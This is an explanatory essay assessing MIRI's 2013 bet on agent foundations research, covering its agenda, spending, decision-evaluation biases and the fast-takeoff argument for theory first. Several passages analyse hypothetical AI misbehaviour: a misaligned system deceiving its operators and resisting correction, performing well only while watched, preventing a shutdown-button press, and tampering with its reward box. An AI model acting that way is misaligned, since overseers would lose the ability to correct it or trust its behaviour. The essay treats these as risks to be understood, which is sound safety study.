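# Was MIRI's Bet on Agent Foundations Reasonable When It Was Made?

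## What did MIRI bet on, and how much did it stake?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its first dozen years, its staff wrote about the problem, tried to persuade others that it mattered, and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to full-time technical research. Most of that research went into what its staff came to call agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised agent should model the world, reason, decide and trust its successors. They hoped this work would help make powerful AI safe before anyone had such a system to test.

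MIRI no longer treats alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue beneficial goals, as its main route to safety. MIRI (2024) concluded that this research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and it now focuses mainly on informing policymakers and the public. People who know the work well disagree about MIRI's choice in 2013, and much of the dispute is about how good that choice was at the time. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy reviewed the research in 2016 and tentatively judged that it had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other work Open Philanthropy might support. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time".

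### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its older name for a stably self-improving AI with humane values (MIRI 2013). The staff had spent dozens of hours on planning that winter and consulted more than twenty outside advisors. MIRI had already handed rationality training to a separate organisation and the Summit to Singularity University, so research was the one activity left.

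Most of the reasons MIRI gave concerned its own position. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had increased its outreach and a new centre was starting at Cambridge, and both had a university prestige that MIRI could not match. Research on strategy (how the technology will develop, and which interventions would help) looked valuable but hard to buy, because very few people could do it and nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. Philosophical research had a similar drawback. A good mathematician, however, can quickly pick up a precisely stated mathematical problem whether or not they share MIRI's worries. MIRI had some small evidence of this, as the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI also believed that its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the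 subject.

In a conversation recorded that October (MIRI 2013), Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave outsiders somewhat different reasons for the strategy. Yudkowsky thought that civilisation was not handling the problem and probably would not, so MIRI should. He doubted that anyone could bring a set of results to a reckless AI project thirty years later and make its system safe; the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, but he gave much of the weight to two other reasons. He expected some strategic insights to come only from attempting the technical work, and he thought that technical problems attracted abler people and more academic interest. Yudkowsky's case depends on a particular picture of how AI will arrive, but a good part of Muehlhauser's would hold even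 if that picture were wrong.

### What the agenda contained

A year later, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's first full research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They divided the problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, keeping that agent cooperative while its makers correct their mistakes, and specifying goals worth pursuing. They called work on the first challenge "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD). HRAD, which covered four topics, was the core of the agenda and had the most questions that researchers could start on immediately. It is also the part that outside reviewers later assessed.

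The first topic was realistic world-models. Standard theories of learning place the learner outside the world it learns about. In the problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964, an agent receives one bit at a time from its environment and predicts the next, and the environment cannot affect the agent in any other way. A real machine, however, runs on hardware inside the world and can tamper with its own sensors. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to state the learning problem for an agent that is part of the world it models. They also wanted to know how an agent could keep its goal when its model changes. For example, if programmers tell a machine to make diamond and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, the machine must still be able to identify diamond after its model of physics changes from simple atoms to quantum mechanics.

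Soares and Fallenstein used "decision theory" for the study of what "the best available action" means. This is hard to define for a deterministic program, because the program will take exactly one action and somebody has to define what would have happened had it taken another. Their example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed, so defection always scores higher, with 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. But the copy runs the same code and must make the same move, so the program can only get 3 or 1, and cooperation is better. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that handles this case and also less clear-cut ones, in which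 the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language or matches the agent's choice only 98 per cent of the time.

Logical uncertainty is the study of how to assign probabilities to statements that one could in principle prove or refute but has not. Ordinary probability theory allows for ignorance of facts, but it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from the facts they have. Suppose a box has one chute at the top, two at the bottom and a Rube Goldberg machine inside, an elaborate chain of ramps and levers. Someone with the complete plans could in principle deduce where a ball will come out, but the deduction may be far too long in practice, so it is sensible to assign odds instead. Ordinary probability theory requires statement B to be at least as probable as statement A if A implies B. To obey that rule everywhere, a reasoner would have to know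 every implication, and a limited reasoner does not.

The last topic, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than they are. An AI that designs a smarter successor cannot check the design by predicting every move the successor will make, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It needs more general grounds for trust. The natural argument would be that the successor reasons in the same way as the AI, that this way of reasoning is sound, and that the successor is therefore sound too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument for agents that rely on formal proof. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that uses one cannot prove that another agent using the same system is sound. MIRI's researchers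 called this the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein also gave a less technical example of the difficulty. Engineers can use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that must run the whole war would be an entirely different problem.

The agenda was less developed outside HRAD. A typical problem in making agents correctable was to write preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Soares and Fallenstein also worried that a system might learn the wrong goal from examples. If its trainers label scenes of happy people as good, it may learn to build many simple animatronic dolls with happy faces.

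Soares and Fallenstein modeled this work on Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves, and did not present it as a blueprint for a machine. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea it is hard to explain why a practical chess program ought to play well. MIRI's *2018 Update* described the purpose of the work as clearing up confusion, so that those who later build advanced AI can understand the problem properly. MIRI was spending money and staff time on concepts that it believed AI developers would one day need but would not come up with in the ordinary course of research.

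### Takeoff and timelines

Whether such concepts would arrive in time, and whether anything else could replace them, depends on timelines and takeoff, which people often confuse. A timeline is how long it will take for human-level AI to arrive. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff is too quick or abrupt for people to learn from failures and correct them along the way. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems change the world, and fail visibly, well before the strongest ones exist.

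A view about when human-level AI will arrive does not imply a view about how long takeoff will last. Someone who expects human-level AI in fifty years may expect the takeoff after it to last a week or a generation. Soares and Fallenstein thought their research would be useful whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred, but this view about timelines does not imply any particular takeoff speed.

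| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Researchers have little time for theory and little chance to learn from failures. | Researchers have decades for theory, but failures still come too late to teach them much. |
| Slow takeoff | Researchers have little time for theory, but they can study weaker systems as these fail. | Researchers have decades for theory and can also experiment on systems that grow steadily closer to the dangerous ones. |

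Agent foundations looks best if there is time for theory to mature and no obvious substitute for it, and worst if time is short and an obvious substitute exists.

### Chronology

- January 2013: the Singularity Institute changes its name, and MIRI (2013) announces the new one on the 30th.
- April 2013: MIRI announces its shift to mathematical research.
- 2014: Soares and Fallenstein write the agent foundations agenda.
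- May 2016: MIRI announces a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from present-day machine learning, to run alongside the original.
- 2017: MIRI starts a set of new research directions, most of them unpublished, and continues with agent foundations.
- December 2020: MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that the research push of 2017 has "largely failed".
- 2024: MIRI announces a new strategy centred on policy and public communication.

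In the 2020 entry, Soares, by then executive director, was writing about the 2017 research directions, not about agent foundations, which MIRI had continued to pursue in parallel. The most ambitious strand of the 2017 work sought a new basis for AI that would replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which engineers train neural networks. Its failure still has some bearing on the original agenda, because two years earlier MIRI had described the newer work as "quite contiguous" with the older, addressing the same confusions but adding software and experiments.

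### Money and people

MIRI staked very little at first. Its April 2013 plan named two staff researchers. One of them, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly the whole year on strategy, and the other, Yudkowsky, had also spent most of the first three months on it. MIRI planned to get much of the mathematics from workshops. Four people had attended the one in November 2012, and twelve were attending another as MIRI wrote the plan. It expected later workshops to have four to eight participants and to cost about $5,000 each. It was not rushing to hire mathematicians, partly because it was short of money and partly because it first wanted evidence about how to produce such research efficiently.

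MIRI's own updates give fairly complete spending figures from 2015 onwards. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI 2017) reported spending of $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016, and planned spending of $2.1 million to $2.5 million for 2017. In its fundraiser that December, MIRI (2017) lowered the 2016 figure slightly and expected to spend less than planned in 2017, because more researchers had left than it had budgeted for. Later totals come from its fundraisers (MIRI 2018, 2019) and its 2024 update, which gives a range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year for 2019 to 2023.

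| Year | Spending | Main work under way |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent foundations |
| 2016 | $1.73 million | Agent foundations; machine-learning agenda from May |
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Agent foundations; start of the new directions |
| 2018 | $3.5 million (estimate in November) | New directions; agent foundations |
| 2019 | About $6 million | New directions; agent foundations |
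| 2020 | $7.7 million | New directions until their abandonment as the main focus; agent foundations |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for new plans; smaller research programmes |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projection) | Policy and communications; some research |

These totals cover the whole organisation, so they give only an upper bound on what MIRI spent on agent foundations. That bound is useful up to 2016 but nearly useless after 2017, because MIRI described the new directions as its largest focus in those years, and in 2023 it began to move towards public awareness and governance. MIRI spent about $5.5 million from 2015 to 2017 and about $17 million from 2018 to 2020. The second figure is a poor measure of what the 2014 agenda cost, because it also covers a different programme that included a good deal of software engineering.

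Staff numbers followed much the same pattern. MIRI expected its research team to grow from about 11 people at the end of 2017 to 20 by February 2020. The growth came largely after MIRI had decided to recruit software engineers as well as mathematicians. In the agent foundations years, it had planned to grow less, slowly raising its budget to $3 million or $4 million a year and stopping at 13 to 17 research staff. Lack of money held it back to some extent, and MIRI (2016) still described itself as fairly funding-constrained. Open Philanthropy calculated that an extra $1.5 million a year would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, or roughly $250,000 to $375,000 each.

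Open Philanthropy observed in 2016 that few people or organisations anywhere worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's dozen researchers, though a small group by the standards of almost any science, were therefore a scarcer resource than the money it spent on them.

### Whose bet was it?

MIRI's leaders were deciding what their own staff should work on. Their main alternatives in 2013 were outreach and strategy research, so the bet should be compared with other things that a small group around Yudkowsky could do well. Even someone who wanted more theory could still object to how MIRI pursued it. Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the October 2013 conversation and later advised Open Philanthropy, doubted whether mathematicians had the best skills for the problem.

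Donors faced a different choice, between MIRI and everything else they could fund. A donor can think poorly of a research agenda and still fund the people who pursue it, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016. It decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations, but still gave $500,000.

How much theory the whole field should have is a separate question, which funders, laboratories and students settle together through their choices. The field might have needed only a handful of theorists, and MIRI might still have been the right place for them. Or MIRI might have chosen well given its people's talents, while its supporters drew too many newcomers into the same work. A good argument that somebody should have been working on logical uncertainty in 2014 supports MIRI's choice fairly directly. It is a weaker argument for doubling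 MIRI's budget, and it doesn't settle whether the next gifted student should have taken up provability logic or machine learning.

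## How can a research decision be judged apart from its result?

MIRI, its donors and the wider field made their choices under uncertainty, while people looking back know a good deal about what followed. A careful decision can turn out badly, and a careless one can turn out well. Judging a decision ex ante means judging it by what people could know when they made it, while judging it ex post means judging it by how it turned out.

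Soares illustrated the difference with roulette, in comments on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A gambler bets on 32, the ball lands on 23, and the gambler says he should have bet on 23. But he couldn't have known where the ball would land. His mistake was to take a bet with a negative expected value, meaning that it loses money on average. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a single number pays 35 to 1, so a $100 bet loses about $2.70 on average whichever number he picks. The bet would have been just as bad if 32 had come up. Soares thought the gambler would learn even more by finding the moments when he could have noticed the problem, such as when his partner tried to explain expected value to him.

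### How knowing the result distorts judgement

Most people accept this reasoning but still fail to follow it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well, even when the person rating it knows everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey found it in five experiments, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform heart surgery on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students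 whether the outcome ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than they did, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with money. They told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although the gamble had an expected value of $240 either way.

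The samples were small, but the main result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the decision were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the surgery succeeded than when it failed, and the gap was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

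Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments. Students read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had supposedly occurred. Students who read only the account gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

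Asking people to set their knowledge aside hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average gap was still 9.2 points, and it was 8.7 when he asked them to guess what uninformed students had said. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a related study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered forecasting it with a higher probability than they had.

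The evidence for hindsight bias in this kind of experiment is more mixed than for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed study reports its result in almost the same words, so it may not be independent. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but it takes little effort to guard against it by relying on documents from the time, which are better evidence of what people believed than their later memories are.

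In MIRI's case these biases could favour either side. A critic who knows that MIRI no longer relies on alignment research may think the objections of 2013 were obviously right. A supporter who has since come to fear advanced AI may overestimate the evidence MIRI had at the time. It helps to look for positions people took at the time, such as Steinhardt's doubts about relying on mathematicians.

### Three tests of a reasonable decision

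When people ask whether MIRI's decision was reasonable, they may have any of three questions in mind:

- Was the choice the best one available, given MIRI's own beliefs?
- Were those beliefs reasonable on the public evidence?
- Did MIRI have a sound process for forming and revising its beliefs?

We can judge the choice by taking MIRI's beliefs as given and comparing the expected value of agent foundations with that of the other things MIRI could have done. Given Yudkowsky's view of the danger, it made sense for MIRI to start technical work early, but not necessarily on logical uncertainty or decision theory, so MIRI could have failed even this test. Passing it would mean little, though, because a gambler who bets on 32 because he is certain it will come up next also passes, even if he has no good reason to be certain.

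The gambler's mistake is in his belief, and much of the serious disagreement about MIRI is also about beliefs. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision maker has from information that the judge also has. Public evidence is shared, but MIRI's researchers also had private grounds, such as their own sense of which mathematical problems were important and tractable. An outsider could not easily check that sense and had no duty to trust it. MIRI could therefore have reasonably pursued the work while a donor just as reasonably declined to fund it.

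Whether a belief turns out to be true depends partly on luck and on whether the available evidence is misleading, as well as on the process used to reach it. Signs of a good process include asking informed critics for their views, writing down what would change one's mind, and then changing it when that happens. MIRI consulted outside advisors before the 2013 decision, which counts in its favour, though it is not clear whether any of them could have changed the plan.

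Observers who go by results can easily misjudge how well someone revises a belief. In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, participants read about a student who drew two cards and won $20 for each red one. The student first chose a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck in which half the cards were red. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck had few red cards, but not after a red one. The student who lost both times therefore made a better decision than the one who won both times. But of the 29 participants who read about two losses, 12 became less willing to let the student choose for them and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read about two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. An organisation that drops a failing plan may be in the losing student's position, so its admission of failure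 is not in itself a sign of a bad process.

### Which year's evidence counts?

"Ex ante" means little without a date, because MIRI faced its choice at least three times, with more evidence each time.

| Dates | MIRI's decision | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Move to mathematics and write the agent foundations agenda | Arguments about advanced AI, the state of AI research at the time, and results from the first workshops |
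| 2016–2017 | Continue the agenda, and add the machine-learning agenda and the new directions | The first years of agent foundations results, Open Philanthropy's review, and progress in machine learning since 2013 |
| 2020 | Look for a new main plan while some of the older work continued | The failure of the 2017 push, several more years of agent foundations results, and further progress in machine learning |

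A result that comes too late to inform one decision may be essential evidence for the next. Disappointing work in 2015 would not show that MIRI was wrong to begin in 2013, but it would have been a reason to reconsider in 2016. Likewise, a good argument for starting in 2013 is not enough to justify continuing in 2020. An unexpected use for the mathematics discovered today would not make the 2013 decision any better unless MIRI had some reason then to expect uses of that kind.

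MIRI's commitment also grew. In 2013 it was small and was partly a way to find out whether such research could succeed, and a weak argument can justify a small trial. By 2017 MIRI had some of that information, and its larger commitment needed a stronger argument.

### How much can one failure show?

A result is still some evidence about the decision behind it. Baron and Hershey point out that people judging a decision can reasonably use its outcome when they don't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead them. Even without such a motive, secrecy leaves outsiders with less information. MIRI published its reasons for the 2014 agenda and much of the resulting work, so outsiders can assess these directly. It published much less about its 2017 directions, so outsiders must rely more on the outcome to judge them.

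Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a single failure may reveal. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an optimist thinks the agenda had a 20 per cent chance of success, a pessimist thinks it had a 2 per cent chance, and a neutral observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The agenda then fails. The optimist expected failure with a probability of 80 per cent and the pessimist with a probability of 98 per cent. The observer's new probability that the optimist was right is

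0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98) ≈ 0.45.

Suppose an observer was evenly split between an optimist, who gave MIRI's agenda a 20 per cent chance of success, and a pessimist, who gave it 2 per cent. The agenda's failure lowers the observer's confidence in the optimist's view only from 50 per cent to about 45. Success would have raised it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or about 91 per cent. It would take eleven independent failures of similar agendas to bring that confidence below 10 per cent, and MIRI had only one agenda. If the optimist had claimed an 80 per cent chance of success, one failure would have lowered it to about 17 per cent.

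How and why the research failed is usually more informative than the fact that it failed. The results might have lacked maturity, meaning that they were not usable by the time people needed them, or applicability, meaning that even finished results would not have helped with the AI systems people actually built. Suppose the pessimist expected 90 per cent of possible failures to come from a lack of applicability, while the optimist expected only 30 per cent to come from that and the rest from a lack of maturity. If the work then fails because it does not apply, the observer's probability that the optimist was right falls from 50 per cent to about 21. If it fails because useful results came too late, the probability rises to about 85. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that a failure can support an optimist who correctly predicted what would go wrong.

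The cause of the failure also affects which of MIRI's beliefs should be revised. If the research ran out of time because powerful AI was arriving sooner than MIRI had expected, the main mistake was about timelines. If capable people worked on the central problems for years and made little progress, the mistake was about how tractable those problems were. If money ran short or researchers left for unrelated reasons, the failure would be weak evidence about the mathematics.

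### When "it was a long shot" becomes an excuse

People can use the same arithmetic to defend almost any failed project. If someone claims only a 2 per cent chance of success, a failure hardly counts against them. Even a long record of failure may not show that they were wrong, since a person who makes fifty independent bets of this kind has about a 36 per cent chance of losing them all. Adding that success would have been immensely valuable is not enough either, because advocates of every other plan to prevent the same disaster can say the same, and the donor still has to choose between them.

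To defend the bet credibly as a long shot, a supporter needs to point to odds that MIRI or its donors stated beforehand. The odds can be rough, but someone who wrote "probably" in 2014 cannot fairly claim in 2020 to have meant one chance in fifty. The supporter also needs reasons from the same period that are specific enough to show why this long shot was better than others and which steps had to go right. Otherwise, it is too easy to choose a flattering explanation after the bet has failed.

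Finally, MIRI should have had stopping conditions, meaning some result, or lack of results by a certain date, that would have led it to cut the work back. Without them, a researcher can call the project a long shot every year and never find a reason to stop. MIRI wrote down some predictions about its work, so readers can check at least part of the long-shot defence against the record.

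## What argument led from a fast takeoff to theory first?

MIRI's staff gave their reasons for theory-first research mainly in the October 2013 conversation, the 2014 agenda, and *MIRI's Approach*, an essay Soares wrote for the 2015 summer fundraiser. None of these sets out the whole argument, but together they contain its seven steps.

| Step | Claim | What mainly supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can correct some errors in a very capable system after they happen. | A fast takeoff |
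| 2 | People therefore need to be confident in the system before they run it. | A fast takeoff |
| 3 | Testing alone cannot give them that confidence. | The gap between test conditions and real use |
| 4 | Understanding the principles behind the system can. | A view of how intelligence works |
| 5 | Idealised agents are the place to find those principles. | Precedents in mathematics and computer science |
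| 6 | The work takes decades, so it must start early. | Timelines, and the slow pace of theory |
| 7 | Nobody else will do it. | The state of AI research at the time |

In a fast takeoff, there may be no chance to recover from the first serious failure, so developers need to be confident that a system is safe before they run it. Timelines matter because decades of theoretical work are useful only if there is time to do it. But neither a fast takeoff nor a long timeline gives any reason to think that understanding the principles would be enough, or that studying idealised agents is the way to find them. The choice of logical uncertainty and decision theory over other safety work depends on those two claims, which are about the nature of intelligence and how science progresses.

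A reader can therefore accept a fast takeoff and still reject the agenda, preferring perhaps to stop people from building the systems at all, or to develop a theory of neural networks instead of ideal reasoners. Dewey's *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015) starts from the same danger but reviews ways to end the period of risk. If every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially as projects accumulate. With an illustrative risk of 5 per cent per project, the chance of surviving 20 projects is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and the chance of surviving 50 is about 8 per cent. Dewey thought a good strategy would have to withstand government involvement and allow for projects that could not or would not commit the resources for a robust solution. A theory of ideal agents does not reduce the risk from projects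 that ignore it. Dewey later became one of the main outside critics of HRAD.

### Why testing would not be enough

In the October 2013 conversation, Steinhardt said Yudkowsky seemed to distrust statistical guarantees of any kind. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them to hold exactly as stated. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel produced no failures, he would trust that the next draw from the same barrel had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, which gives 1 in 1,002. The estimate does not apply if the next draw comes from a different barrel.

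Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tests an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then runs it once in the real world is in this position. He called the problem context change. According to MIRI's transcript, he expected it to be especially bad for a superintelligence, which would operate under conditions nobody could have tested on a weaker system. If the system could also rewrite its own code, every rewrite would be another chance for a permanent error.

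Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause faults. He included testing, so he was claiming only that it would not be enough. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because space is a very restricted environment where little can go wrong, and he doubted that the methods would work in messier settings. In the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published afterwards, he also held that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. These objections challenge the idea that formal understanding can make up for the limits of testing, but they do little to dispute the limits themselves.

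Soares's main example of the limits of testing came from a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Human engineers build oscillators with capacitors, but one of the evolved designs avoided them, used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver, and amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested their algorithm on a simulated board that included only the features they considered relevant, they would probably have left out radio, and no amount of testing on that board would have revealed the trick.

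This is good evidence that a simulated test covers only what the tester thought to include, and that a powerful search may exploit something else. It is weaker evidence that such surprises are dangerous. The circuit harmed nobody, and moving it away from the computer would have exposed the fault. Bird and Layzell worked out what had happened and published it, which is how people hope to learn from weak systems in a slow takeoff.

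The radio was harmless, so the argument for catastrophe also needs the claim that a very capable system's failures would be serious and hard to see. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a version of the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it. Such a system could do well on a test because its operators were watching.

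In the 2013 conversation, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed waiting. He agreed that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems eventually, but thought it odd to attempt them by pure theory when better AI would bring better tools. He thought the right laboratory was one where researchers could experiment with an actual AI. Yudkowsky replied that development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, so that by the time the tools were good, too little time might remain to use them. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that was both very helpful with these problems and safe.

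Takeoff speed matters more to this dispute than to any other part of the argument. Karnofsky's plan needs a period in which AI is capable enough to help with the research but not yet capable enough to cause a disaster. A fast takeoff makes that period very short. In a slow takeoff it could last for years, and waiting would look much more sensible. Yudkowsky's doubt about building an assistant that is both helpful and safe would still need an answer.

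### From understanding to idealised agents

Soares and Fallenstein thought that formally understanding a system meant knowing precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why the practical system should solve it. The second part has to wait until there is a system to study, but theorists can start on the first immediately. This explains why MIRI's researchers worked on abstract problems, though those problems may not resemble the ones engineers eventually face.

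To find such problems, Soares asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. He returned to the agenda's diamond example and asked how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter to pursue a single goal, filling the universe with as much diamond as possible.

With that much computing power, some tasks are easy in principle. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program can treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and chooses the answers with the highest predicted scores. It never has to look inside a hypothesis, because only the predicted score matters. But if the box can be broken, the program will probably find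 that it can score even higher by opening the box and changing the score.

The diamond-making program gets no score from outside, so it has to model the world, predict what would happen under each possible plan, and check how much diamond each prediction contains. It can't do this with the hypotheses in the box example, which predict only what the program will observe and have no labelled carbon atoms to count. A programmer would need a kind of model in which the program can find carbon atoms and the bonds between them, even after it revises its understanding of physics. Soares pointed out that nobody knew how to write such a program even for an unlimited computer. He took this as a sign that an idea was missing, since faster hardware would not help.

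A person could avoid the difficulty by pressing a reward button whenever the machine does something useful for making diamond. Soares accepted that this was much easier, but he did not think that correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system could always be reduced to maximising a signal controlled by someone far less intelligent.

Many problems would remain hard with unlimited computing power, and MIRI used three filters to choose among them:

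- **Tractable:** researchers can do productive mathematical work on the problem today.
- **Uncrowded:** ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification, the use of proofs to check that software behaves correctly, absolutely crucial, but left it out because an active community was already studying it.
- **Critical:** people cannot safely hand the problem over to a machine until they have solved it themselves. An AI would have its own reasons to improve its computer vision, but an AI with an incentive to resist correction is a poor choice to design correctable AI.

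Soares considered these filters fairly uncontroversial, and they are sensible as filters. But none of them tests whether a solution would help with the AI systems people actually build. He relied on the initial question for that, reasoning that anything still unsolvable in a much easier case must be a gap in the basic theory, and that filling the gap would help whatever the design of the eventual machine. He called this the controversial part of the approach.

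In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell objected that unlimited computing power was the wrong simplification. He compared AI to computer graphics, where the best programs are huge collections of approximations and people judge a new technique by trying it, because nobody can usefully analyse the whole. Another commenter suggested that the diamond problem came from imagining a machine with one true model of the world. In their view, a machine with limited resources would switch between several rough models, and anyone building a general AI would have to make those models fit together, whether or not they cared about safety. If that was right, the problem was real but did not pass MIRI's own "uncrowded" filter.

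Soares answered Cannell with the example of expert systems, which researchers built in the 1970s to reason from databases of facts using many hand-written rules. Those researchers could have said that the world is too messy for anything more principled. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and made a class of improvised methods obsolete. Soares thought AI was still missing several ideas as important as that one. Cannell replied that graphical models had quickly displaced expert systems only in a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In speech recognition, computer vision and robotics, improvised systems had lasted for decades, and neural networks were only now replacing most of them.

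Cannell's account challenges the view that progress in AI has to wait for theory, which MIRI did not hold. Soares and Fallenstein feared that people would reach superintelligence with heuristics they only partly understood, and the success of neural networks made that more plausible. The disagreement was over whether safety needs a theory when capability does not, and the history of expert systems offers little evidence on that question.

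By 2017 MIRI's worry had become more specific, and its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed readers to a new account of the key motivations for HRAD by Jessica Taylor, one of its researchers. An AI system can contain reasoning that its designers understand, such as a search procedure they wrote, and also reasoning that emerges inside a trained component and that they cannot follow. The Go-playing program AlphaGo combined a well-understood tree search with a neural network that judged positions in a way its designers could not follow. If skilful planning first appears in the part designers don't understand, it may come with a goal they didn't choose. HRAD was an attempt to find a simple core of good reasoning, so that designers could build the planning into a part they understood.

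This version of the argument better explains why MIRI wanted a theory of reasoning in particular. It depends on such a simple core existing, on theorists finding it, and on developers agreeing to build AI around it, and a fast takeoff makes none of these more likely. Even if all three were true, decision theory might not be the best way to look for the core, since researchers could also study how planning arises in trained systems.

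### The chess analogy

Soares's favourite precedent was computer chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax. Part of his reasoning was that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the last. Shannon's 1950 paper answered this objection by describing how a machine could choose its moves by searching a tree of possible moves. Someone who knew only what Poe knew could not have written a chess program, however fast the computer.

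The example shows that a very clever person can be wrong about what is possible because they lack a concept, and that a theorist can supply the concept long before a machine can make full use of it. Soares also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out the theory of computation before there were modern computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability a firm foundation after centuries in which mathematicians' and philosophers' arguments had led to paradoxes.

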